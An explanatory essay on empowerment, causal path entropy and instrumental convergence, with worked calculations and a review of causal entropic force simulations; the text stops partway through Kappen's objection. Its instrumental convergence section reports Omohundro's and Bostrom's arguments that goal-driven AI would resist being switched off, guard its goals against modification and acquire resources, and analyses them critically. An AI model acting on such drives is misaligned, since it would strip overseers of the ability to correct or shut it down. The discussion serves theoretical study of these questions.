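# Empowerment, causal entropy and instrumental convergence: measuring an agent's control over its future

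## What idea do these measures share, and what is instrumental convergence?

Empowerment and causal path entropy both measure how open an agent's future is. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a program that plays a game. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in their 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Empowerment is roughly the most that an agent's actions could determine about what it later observes. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed causal path entropy in 2013 to measure how varied a system's possible future paths are. Researchers have suggested both as motives for agents with no assigned goal. Both also resemble the "power" in the instrumental convergence thesis, a well-known argument about advanced AI. The thesis is that some things, such as survival and resources, help with almost any goal, so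 many different agents are likely to pursue them.

The intuition behind the measures is that, other things equal, it is better to have options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start from a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they do not reach that answer by working out how their whole life would go with the corkscrew and without it. They would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues call the common element preparedness: it is good to keep one's options open, or to be where one's actions have the greatest influence on one's surroundings. (Having many options and having much influence are not obviously the same thing, and a good deal turns on the difference.)

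Klyubin and colleagues collected similar cases. A high-status chimpanzee has more choice of mates. In the board game Othello, a player's "mobility" is the number of moves open to them, and more is better, all else being equal. The researchers' rule of thumb for anyone unsure what to do is to move towards more status, money and control. Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, an essay on intelligent machines, contains nearly the same example as the corkscrew, in which a robot can reach more futures when it holds a tool.

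Klyubin and colleagues had both a practical and a biological reason to turn this into mathematics. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a separate scoring function for every task, and Klyubin and colleagues wanted one that would work for any body in any environment. Natural selection also gives an animal very little feedback during its life, so a general-purpose signal that it is in a good place might help it survive. Salge and colleagues turn this into the hypothesis that evolved organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, and they acknowledge that nothing published by then had settled it.

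### Agents, worlds and rewards

All of these measures assume the same loop. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from its sensors and takes an action. The action changes the world, which then produces the next observation. The agent's actions therefore affect its later observations only through the world, and some of their effects are never observed. For example, a robot that pushes a box it cannot detect changes the world without changing anything it will observe.

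The standard mathematical version of the loop is the Markov decision process. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, give its parts:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the situation;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every pair of present state and action;
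- a reward function, which attaches a number to each step;
- a probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the agent observes only part of the state, the process is "partially observable".

A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, the aim is usually to find a policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is discounted by multiplying it by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted, while one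 with γ near 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

Without its reward function, a decision process describes what the agent could do and what would probably happen if it did. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls this a rewardless decision process, and it contains everything needed to calculate empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, similarly notes that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. An idle agent therefore has the same empowerment as a busy one with the same body in the same place.

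### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If a variable *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p(x)*, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. When there are *n* equally likely outcomes the entropy is log₂ *n*, so two fair coins together have 2 bits.

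Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells someone, on average, about another. It is the entropy of the second variable minus whatever entropy is left once the first is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and shouts the result to a listener next door, who mishears one time in ten. The listener hears "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, which is 1 bit of entropy. Someone who knows how the coin fell still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what the listener heard. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the listener always heard the opposite of the truth, the mutual information would be a full bit, because reversing what they heard would always give the correct result. Two coins tossed separately have a mutual information of zero, however random each is.

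Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the two terms of the formula as variety and controllability. If *X* is the agent's action and *Y* is what it later observes, the first term is large when many different observations can occur, and the second is small when the action determines which one occurs. Mutual information is high only if both conditions hold.

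Now suppose that the person next door does not toss the coin but places it, to send a message. How much gets through depends on how they use it. If they always place it heads up, the mutual information between the coin and what the listener hears is zero, because there was nothing to find out. If they place it heads up nine times in ten, it is 0.21 bits. With heads and tails equally often it is 0.53 bits, and no other way of placing the coin does better. That maximum is the channel capacity:

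$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

A channel here is the set of probabilities *p(y|x)* of each output *y* given each input *x*. Mutual information depends on both the channel and how often the sender uses each input, while capacity depends only on the channel.

Klyubin and colleagues point out another difference between mutual information and capacity that matters for measuring control. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin carries as much information about the report as the report does about the coin. It can also be high when neither variable affects the other. If two people watch the same fair toss and write down the result, their records share 1 bit, but neither person can send the other anything by changing what they write. Capacity is defined for a sender who can set the input at will, so it has a direction, from cause to effect.

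### Motivation without an assigned reward

In most reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward function for the task, such as a game score or the distance to a target. This reward is extrinsic. Intrinsic motivation is instead a drive computed from the agent's own relation to its world. Aubret and colleagues illustrate the everyday distinction with two students doing the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other to get a good grade.

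Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are both numbers that a program tries to maximise, but they come from different sources. Under Aubret and colleagues' stricter criterion, an intrinsic reward comes from comparing pieces of information regardless of what they mean. A reward for winning at chess requires someone to say which positions count as wins. A measure of how strongly the agent's moves affect what it observes needs no such definition, and would be the same if every label on the board were scrambled. The two kinds of reward can be combined, usually as a weighted sum.

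*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) identifies three types of intrinsic motivation that researchers use in both machine learning and psychology: novelty, information gain and empowerment. Novelty and information gain reward the agent for encountering or learning something new. An agent driven by empowerment instead maximises the link between its actions and their outcomes "regardless of the reward value of those outcomes", as *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) puts it, and learning is not part of the target. Salge and colleagues say explicitly that they did not design the measure for exploration. If an empowerment maximiser already has high empowerment in a place it does not understand, it may have no incentive to explore, whereas a curious agent would.

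Under the maximum occupancy principle, a more radical proposal, agents act to make their future sequences of actions and states as varied as possible. In Kiefer's account, this reverses the usual assumption that curiosity evolved because it leads to reward. Food is worth having because an agent must stay alive to keep varying its actions.

Although these measures are called "intrinsic", a designer still chooses the agent's sensors, its actions and the horizon, which is the number of future time steps the measure covers. Salge and colleagues concede that these choices can affect the result.

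### Instrumental convergence

The corkscrew argument is about an agent that does not know what it will want. Instrumental convergence is about an agent that has a definite goal, and what an observer can predict about the agent without knowing that goal.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that AI systems with very different goals would behave alike in several ways. His example is a robot with the harmless-sounding goal of playing chess. In the accompanying talk, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own standard being switched off is a very bad outcome, and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more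 of these is better for almost all goals. Omohundro adds that such systems will try to improve themselves and protect their goals from modification. He calls these tendencies "drives" and says that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, first argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, a final goal being one that an agent has for its own sake. A very capable machine might care only about the decimal places of pi. But even then, he argues, some intermediate goals would recur, and he lists five:

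- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists later can do more for its goal.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent whose goal has changed will stop working for the present one.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning makes for better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter and energy can serve almost any project.

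Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel and sometimes resist. He notes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps with nearly everything else a person might want to do.

Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis contains two claims. The first is that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He joins them with the word "implying", but the first is about means and ends, and could be true in a world with no agents, while the second is a prediction about behaviour. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* summarises Bostrom's view as one about which means are worth pursuing for a wide range of ends, which is close to the first claim. Turner and colleagues,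 who later proved theorems about when optimal agents tend to seek power, likewise define "convergently instrumental" actions as those that help with a range of objectives.

The inference from "useful for many goals" to "likely to be pursued" needs further premises. The agent must choose its actions by reasoning about their consequences, it must notice that the thing is useful, and the benefits must at least match the drawbacks. Bostrom gives cases where a premise fails. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself there for life and then digests part of its brain, which uses energy but no longer serves a purpose. An agent that arrives after its competitors have taken all the resources may have no reason to seek any. An agent may deliberately change its final goals if others will only make deals with a partner whose goals they can trust. Bostrom also warns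 that convergent reasons do not make behaviour easy to predict in detail, since a very intelligent agent may find ways to gain resources or safety that no human has thought of.

None of this refutes the thesis, which is explicitly about many agents, not all. But evidence for the first claim is not yet evidence for the second, because a proof that states with many options are useful for most goals would not show whether any particular machine will head for them.

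### The four rooms

The measures are easier to compare in one small world than in a different example for each. This world has four starting rooms, each with four buttons, and four end rooms, one for each button. An agent that enters an end room can never leave it. Each press takes one time step, the agent can always see which room it is in, and nothing has an assigned reward.

In the closed cell, the buttons do nothing and the agent stays where it is. In the hub, each button has its own end room and always leads there. In the slippery hub, a button leads to its own end room with probability 0.7 and to each of the other three with probability 0.1. In the roulette room, every button leads to an end room drawn uniformly at random, so it makes no difference which button the agent presses.

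| Starting room | Chance of reaching the button's own end room | Chance of reaching each of the other three | Chance of staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cell | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hub | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slippery hub | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Roulette room | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

If an agent presses buttons at random, the hub, the slippery hub and the roulette room all send it to each end room a quarter of the time. To tell the three apart, someone would need a record of which button the agent pressed as well as where it ended up.

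## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment treats an agent's actions as a message that the agent sends, through the world, to its own sensors. The more information it could send this way, the more its actions can determine what it later observes. Klyubin and colleagues give two simple cases. An agent with a hundred different actions has no control if they all lead to the same observation. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states, and can tell them apart, has two futures to choose from, or 1 bit of empowerment.

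Their formal definition uses the channel capacity between a sequence of *n* actions and the state that the agent observes *n* steps later. The *n*-step empowerment of a state *s* is

$$E_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s)$$

Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the actions, *S*ₙ is the observation after the last of them, and the maximum runs over every probability distribution on sequences of *n* actions. The agent chooses the whole sequence at the start and carries it out without observing anything along the way.

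Channel capacity assumes that the sender can set the input freely, so records of the agent's past actions are not enough to determine the channel's probabilities. Salge and colleagues define the channel by intervention, which means setting the action from outside and observing what follows.

### What the agent could do and what it does

Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures potential influence. Suppose the hub has a fifth button, "wait", that keeps the agent where it is. The agent can now choose among five outcomes, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Its empowerment is the same even if it presses "wait" every time and so exerts no influence. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the capacity "potential" empowerment and the influence that a particular set of policies exerts "effective" empowerment, and notes that recent work does not always distinguish them.

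*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls the distribution that achieves the maximum "a device for scoring the state". The distribution does not predict behaviour, so an agent motivated by empowerment needs a further rule for turning scores into actions. The usual rule, which Salge and colleagues describe, is to take the action whose possible next states have the highest average empowerment. In the hub with the extra button, an agent following this rule waits forever, because no button does anything in the end rooms and their empowerment is therefore zero.

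"Maximising empowerment" is therefore ambiguous. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses the phrase for training a policy both to approach the capacity of its present state and to visit states with high capacity. These two aims conflict in this hub, because a policy that approaches the capacity must press all five buttons equally often.

### Empowerment in a deterministic world

In a deterministic world each action sequence has exactly one result. Anyone who knows the sequence knows the outcome, so *H*(*S*ₙ | *A*₁…*A*ₙ) is zero and the mutual information is just the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is highest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one sequence for each end state it can distinguish and using those sequences equally often. Hence

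$$E_n(s)=\log_2(\text{number of distinguishable states reachable in } n \text{ steps})$$

Klyubin and colleagues apply this to an infinite grid on which an agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay still. The agent can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step and 3.70 bits for two. Choosing uniformly at random among the 25 two-step sequences gives only 3.54 bits, because some of the 13 reachable cells are reached by more sequences than others, and five sequences return the agent to its starting point.

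### The four rooms

In the closed cell only one outcome is possible, so empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. In the hub four outcomes are possible, so it is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

The slippery hub needs the full formula. Whichever button the agent presses, the uncertainty about where it will land is the same:

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3\times 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 1.357 \text{ bits}$$

The agent cannot change this figure of 1.357 bits by using some buttons more often than others, so the best it can do is make the end rooms equally likely overall. Pressing the buttons equally often achieves this, giving 2 bits of variety and an empowerment of 2 − 1.357 = 0.643 bits. The roulette room also has 2 bits of variety, but knowing which button was pressed still leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment is zero.

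| Starting room | Variety of outcomes, in bits | Uncertainty left once the button is known, in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slippery hub | 2 | 1.357 | 0.643 |
| Roulette room | 2 | 2 | 0 |

These values are the same for every horizon of one step or more, because nothing the agent does after its first press makes any difference.

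The meaning of 0.643 bits is less clear for an agent that presses only once. Capacity has an exact meaning for repeated use, where a sender with a good enough code could transmit up to 0.643 bits per press with an error rate as low as desired. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this holds only in the limit of infinitely many presses. An agent in the slippery hub gets one press and reaches the end room of its choice 70% of the time, yet its empowerment is only about a third of what it would be in the hub that doesn't slip.

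### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The four rooms are symmetrical enough to solve by hand. For other noisy channels, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which finds the best distribution by repeated correction:

1. Give every action the same probability. (Any starting distribution works if no probability is zero, because the algorithm only ever multiplies probabilities and could never bring a zero back.)
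2. Work out the overall probability *q(s)* of each outcome under the current action probabilities.
3. For each action, calculate how far its own outcomes differ from that overall pattern:

$$d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{q(s)}$$

4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power *d(a)*, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average of *d(a)*, weighted by the action probabilities, has settled. That average is the estimate of empowerment.

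Suppose the hub's fifth button sends the agent to a random end room instead of making it wait. At first each button has probability 1/5, and every end room is equally likely. For each of the four ordinary buttons *d* is 2 bits. For the random button it is 0, because pressing it produces exactly the overall pattern. The first estimate is 4/5 × 2 = 1.6 bits. Step 4 then multiplies the ordinary buttons' probabilities by 4 and the random button's by 1. After rescaling, the random button's share falls from 1/5 to 1/17, and the next two rounds reduce it to 1/65 and 1/257. The algorithm gradually eliminates this button, which adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. Meanwhile the estimates rise from 1.6 to 1.88, 1.97 and 1.99, approaching the true value of 2.

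The true capacity lies between the weighted average of *d* and the largest single *d*, so the error can't exceed the gap between those two values. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a gap of this kind to certify their capacity calculations.

Empowerment is hard to compute over long horizons. For *n*-step empowerment, the algorithm treats each sequence of *n* actions as a single "action", and each round has to go through every sequence. The number of sequences grows exponentially with *n*. With five actions available at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty.

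In a deterministic world, calculating empowerment only requires finding out which states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, try a random sample of action sequences and count the different end states. They tested this with ten reachable states. If random sequences reach all ten equally often, well under 50 samples are enough for a good estimate. If 91% of sequences end in the same state and each of the others has a 1% chance, their formula implies that 100 samples will find fewer than seven of the ten on average. The method therefore underestimates empowerment when random sequences rarely reach some of the states available to the agent.

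Another approach, "impoverished empowerment", keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from where they end. Salge and colleagues report that a little noise helps, because without it two sequences that end in neighbouring cells count for as much as two that end far apart.

### Continuous systems and water-filling

A robot arm has continuous positions and forces, so its states cannot be counted. The capacity may even be infinite, because a real number with unlimited precision can carry unlimited information. A finite answer requires both noise and a limit on the actions. Without noise, the agent could tell the results of even the closest actions apart, and without a limit, it could space its actions so widely that the noise no longer mattered. Dividing the continuum into bins makes the states countable but can create false differences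 in empowerment. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. It appears more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0 only because 1.5 is next to a rounding boundary.

The linear-Gaussian approximation avoids bins. It assumes that small changes in the actions have proportional effects on the observation, and that the noise follows a bell curve:

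$$S = TA + Z$$

*A* is the list of actions, *T* is a matrix that gives their effects, and *Z* is the noise. There is also a limit *P* on the average squared size of the actions, which engineers call a power budget. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into independent directions. In direction *i*, the world multiplies the agent's push by a gain σᵢ. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, empowerment is

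$$E=\max_{\sum_i P_i\le P}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\sigma_i^2P_i\right)$$

where *P*ᵢ is the part of the budget spent on direction *i*. (Salge and colleagues print the gain unsquared, but the squared form follows from their model.)

The rule for dividing the budget is called water-filling. The budget is like water poured into a tank whose floor has a different height in each direction, 1/σᵢ², so the floor is lowest where the gain is highest. The water collects first in the direction where the agent has the strongest effect, and reaches a weaker direction only when the level rises above the floor there. The depth of water in each direction is that direction's share of the budget.

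Because the split depends on the size of the budget, the ranking of states can depend on it too. Suppose one state has a single effective direction with a squared gain of 8, and another has two directions, each with a squared gain of 2. With a budget of 1, their empowerments are 1.58 and 1.00 bits. With a budget of 10, they are 3.17 and 3.46 bits, so the order reverses. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum, where a larger budget created a ridge of high empowerment around the position in which it hangs straight down, because a strong motor can move the pendulum from there to any other state. They also question the use of this kind of budget, since a real motor usually has a hard maximum force rather than a limit on its average squared force.

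*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) approximates the effects of small actions as linear changes to the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing. It then calculates empowerment by water-filling, assuming Gaussian actions and adding observation noise. A separate matrix selects which parts of the future state count as observed. The method is fast, but it blurs abrupt changes, such as the moment when an agent comes within reach of something it can move. Other researchers use learned approximations, and *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) is an early example.

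### How sensors and horizon change the result

Empowerment measures only effects that the agent can observe. Klyubin and colleagues show this by putting a box on their infinite grid and calculating five-step empowerment around it. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to up to 7.79 bits near it, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can change the world just as much. When the box is too heavy to move, sensing it makes no difference, and empowerment is slightly lower nearby because the box blocks some routes.

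The scores for the four rooms also depend on what the agent can sense. Suppose two of the end rooms are red, two are blue, and the agent can detect only the colour. The hub's empowerment then falls from 2 bits to 1, and the slippery hub's from 0.643 to 0.278. If instead the agent can tell all the rooms apart and also has a display showing the last button it pressed, every starting room scores exactly 2 bits, including the closed cell, because each button produces a different observation. Salge and colleagues describe the general version of this problem, in which an agent that senses all its past actions has the same empowerment everywhere.

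Empowerment also depends on what the agent can tell about where it starts. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) gives the example of a line of three cells on which an agent can move left, move right or stay. One-step empowerment is 1.58 bits in the middle and 1 bit at either end, where a wall blocks one of the moves. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end and cannot tell which, empowerment falls to 0.58 bits, because the agent no longer knows what each move will do.

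A horizon can be too short or too long. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a cell with walls one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. A lobby in which every button leads to the hub has a one-step empowerment of zero and a two-step empowerment of 2 bits. With a long enough horizon, an agent in a maze of 100 cells can reach every cell from every other, so all of them score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and empowerment no longer distinguishes between them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that know everything and can do everything find no place better than another. They conclude that empowerment is informative only for agents with limits, but leave open how to choose the right limits.

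*The Geometry of Empowerment* replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, so the discount factor sets the effective horizon. This makes the cut-off gradual, but someone still has to choose the discount factor.

### Fixed sequences and feedback

The definition so far is "open loop", meaning the agent commits to a sequence of actions and follows it without looking at the results along the way. In a "closed loop", it can look at each result before choosing its next action. Being able to look makes no difference in the four rooms, where only the first press matters, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere.

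Suppose every button in a lobby sends the agent at random to one of four copies of the hub. In the first copy, each button leads to the end room with the same number. Each further copy shifts the wiring by one. An agent that fixes both presses in advance ends up in a random room, so the lobby's open-loop empowerment over two steps is 0 bits. If the agent checks which copy it is in before pressing again, it can reach any end room with certainty. It then has four reliable plans with different results, so its empowerment is 2 bits.

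Ordinary mutual information is the wrong tool when there is feedback, because the world then influences the actions as well. If the agent always pressed the button whose number matched its copy of the hub, its actions would share 2 bits with the copy it visited, although it had no say in which copy that was. Capdepuy therefore used directed information, which the information theorist James Massey had introduced in 1990:

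$$I(A\to S)=\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

Each term is the number of bits of information that the actions so far provide about the next state, beyond what the earlier states provide. The total is zero for the agent that matches its button to its copy. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all ways of choosing actions in response to what has happened so far. Abel and colleagues (2025) treat directed information as the right basis for defining empowerment in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*.

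Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this form but also change the output from the final state to the whole trajectory. Even the blind agent in the lobby then scores 2 bits, because an observer who knows which copy it passed through can work out which button it pressed there. In a deterministic world, this form of empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. On the open grid with five steps, it is 11.6 bits instead of 5.93, because different routes to the same cell now count separately. Closed-loop and open-loop figures are therefore comparable only if both use the same output.

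Counting trajectories also makes long horizons much cheaper when the agent observes the full state. Closed-loop empowerment over *n* steps then satisfies

$$E_n(s)=\max_{p(a)}\Big[I(A;S'\mid s)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,E_{n-1}(s')\Big]$$

where *S′* is the next state. An extra step requires one more calculation for each state, so the cost grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a recursion of this type.

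Feedback makes little difference in deterministic worlds, where an agent that knows its starting state can predict everything it would see. Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that the same would be true in most scenarios, but *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) gives a noisy grid world where feedback matters. An agent in the middle of the grid that follows a fixed sequence of actions becomes more likely to be reset as the sequence gets longer. Open-loop scores are therefore highest in a corridor in the corner, while closed-loop scores are highest in the middle. An agent that used the open-loop scores would head for a place where it has less control, even if it could react perfectly well to what it saw.

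### Is the measure local, universal and task-independent?

Klyubin and colleagues wanted empowerment to be local and universal, and Salge and colleagues add that it is task-independent. Each description is true in a limited sense.

Empowerment is local because an agent needs to know only what its next *n* actions would do from its current state. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have short average distances to all the others, so a local calculation gave some information about the whole maze. This isn't guaranteed in general, because the world may be completely different one step beyond the *n*-step horizon. The calculation also depends on the agent's model of what its actions do. If the agent has barely explored a place, its predictions there will be poor, and the calculation treats its ignorance as real noise. The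 agent may then avoid a place that would have given it more control.

The formula applies to any system with actions and observations. Salge and colleagues mention systems as different as money in a bank account and the sugar around a bacterium. Scores from different systems share a unit, but they are not necessarily comparable. A finer sensor or a different time step can change an agent's score without changing what the agent can do, as in the example of the display in the closed cell.

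Empowerment is task-independent because its definition includes no goal. A designer can still influence the result by choosing the sensors, as Salge and colleagues recommend. If the calculation includes only the agent's location, for example, empowerment measures only the agent's control over where it goes. Without such a choice, every distinguishable difference counts equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies, yet control over the dust adds just as many bits. Turner and colleagues have constructed cases in which a state's empowerment does not match its usefulness for many goals. Salge and colleagues also accept that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low. All four end rooms are such states, so an agent whose task is to be in end room 3 has to give up all its empowerment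 to get there.

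## What is causal entropy, and can it explain intelligent behaviour?

Causal path entropy, the variety of a system's possible future paths, comes from physics, where Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer used it to define a hypothetical force. In their simulations, objects under this force balanced a pole and knocked a disc out of a tube, and they suggested that the same principle might underlie adaptive behaviour in general. (Causally conditioned entropy, which some researchers also call "causal entropy", is a different quantity.)

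### From entropic forces to causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because of entropy. Rubber consists of long chain molecules that heat keeps rearranging. A chain can crumple in an enormous number of ways but can be nearly straight in only a few, so random rearrangement tends to shorten it. Nothing attracts one end to the other. Physicists describe this tendency as an entropic force:

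$$F = T\,\nabla S$$

*T* is the temperature and *S* is the entropy of the large-scale state, which here is the distance between the chain's ends. The gradient ∇*S* gives the direction in which entropy rises and how steeply. This is the same entropy as the one measured in bits, except that physicists use natural logarithms and multiply by Boltzmann's constant, *k*_B.

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, replaced the arrangements a system could have now with the paths it could follow from now on. They group together all the paths of duration τ that begin in the same present state *x*₀, and define the causal path entropy of that state as

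$$S_c(x_0,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

The integral runs over every possible path *x(t)*, and τ is the horizon. If the paths can be counted, this is the entropy of the path.

The path probabilities depend on what the system does at each moment, so the four rooms have no causal path entropy until someone specifies how the agent behaves. If the agent presses buttons at random, and a path is the list of rooms it passes through, the closed cell scores 0 bits. The hub, the slippery hub and the roulette room all score 2 bits, although their empowerment differs.

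The causal entropic force is then

$$F = T_c\,\nabla S_c$$

The causal entropic force pushes the system towards present states with more varied futures. The "causal path temperature" *T*_c sets the strength of this push, but it is not the temperature of anything. *T*_c and the time horizon τ together determine the force completely. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force disappears if the horizon shrinks to zero, if the dynamics are the same everywhere in space, or if the system and its environment are deterministic.

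An ordinary entropic force results from random motion that physicists already know about, whereas the causal version adds to the known laws of physics. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) explained that there is no real reason why particles should obey it, and that the researchers "just imposed that property".

To calculate the force, Wissner-Gross and Freer assume that a heat bath gives the pushed parts of the system a fresh random kick at short, regular intervals. The force on part *j* becomes

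$$F_j=-\frac{2T_c}{T_r}\int f_j(0)\,\Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\ln\Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

where *T*_r is the temperature of the heat bath and *f*_j(0) is the first kick. Every possible future begins with a kick in some direction. The formula averages those first kicks, giving each future a weight equal to its contribution to path entropy. If the futures that begin with a kick to the left contribute more, the force points left. The calculation counts variety in the whole system, including objects that the force does not push.

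### What the simulated objects did

In the simplest demonstration, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a two-dimensional box. The centre is farthest from the walls, so the fewest random paths starting there hit a wall. With diffusion alone, the particle's average position would have drifted to the centre, but its most likely position would have stayed where it started.

The second system was a pole hinged to a cart, a standard test in control engineering. The force acted only on the cart, and the pole started out hanging straight down. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer's explanation is that an upright pole can fall to any other angle with little effort, whereas a hanging one has to be lifted. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its momentum.

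The other two demonstrations copied tests that researchers have given to animals. In the tool-use puzzle, inspired by work on chimpanzees and crows, the force acted on a large disc that represented the animal. One small disc lay in the open and another rested inside a tube too narrow for the large disc. The large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, where it knocked the trapped one free. The large disc could then push that one around too.

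In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments could each push down on a handle. A string joined the handles and ran round a bar that carried a third disc that neither could reach. The two discs lined up, pushed at the same time and brought the third disc within reach, although the force on each was calculated independently. Chimpanzees, rooks and elephants have faced similar tasks.

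The simulated discs had no programmed goal of retrieving anything, but path entropy counts the movements of every object. The trapped disc began in a fixed position, so freeing it made new paths possible. The scene also contained a small disc of the right size and very little else. For the cooperation puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone, and staggered the starting positions so that timing mattered. These choices made the puzzle a test of coordination, but they also made coordination the way to increase the number of possible futures.

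Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies and its horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale. For the pole, the force had to supply enough energy to lift it, and the horizon had to be longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

The largest ingredient in the simulations was foresight, which nothing in them had to learn. The force at each moment depends on the probabilities of all the paths up to the horizon, so computing it requires knowing how the discs, tube and string will behave. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could estimate the force by sampling imagined futures from a learned model of its world. Such an agent would already have much of what people usually mean by intelligence, and the causal entropic force would only determine what it used that intelligence for.

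### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that under the stated assumptions the force is zero. He considers any system whose next state is its present state, plus a predictable change, plus random noise:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+f(x_t)+\text{noise}$$

The function *f* can be as complicated as one likes, and can include gravity, springs and the motion of a pole on a cart.

Such a system is Markov, so the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps:

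$$S(x_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big\langle s(x_t)\big\rangle$$

Here *s(x)* is the uncertainty about the next state when the system is in state *x*, and the angle brackets denote an average over the states the system might be in at time *t* if it began at *x*₀. The starting state can therefore affect path entropy only by making the system more or less likely to visit states where the next step is uncertain.

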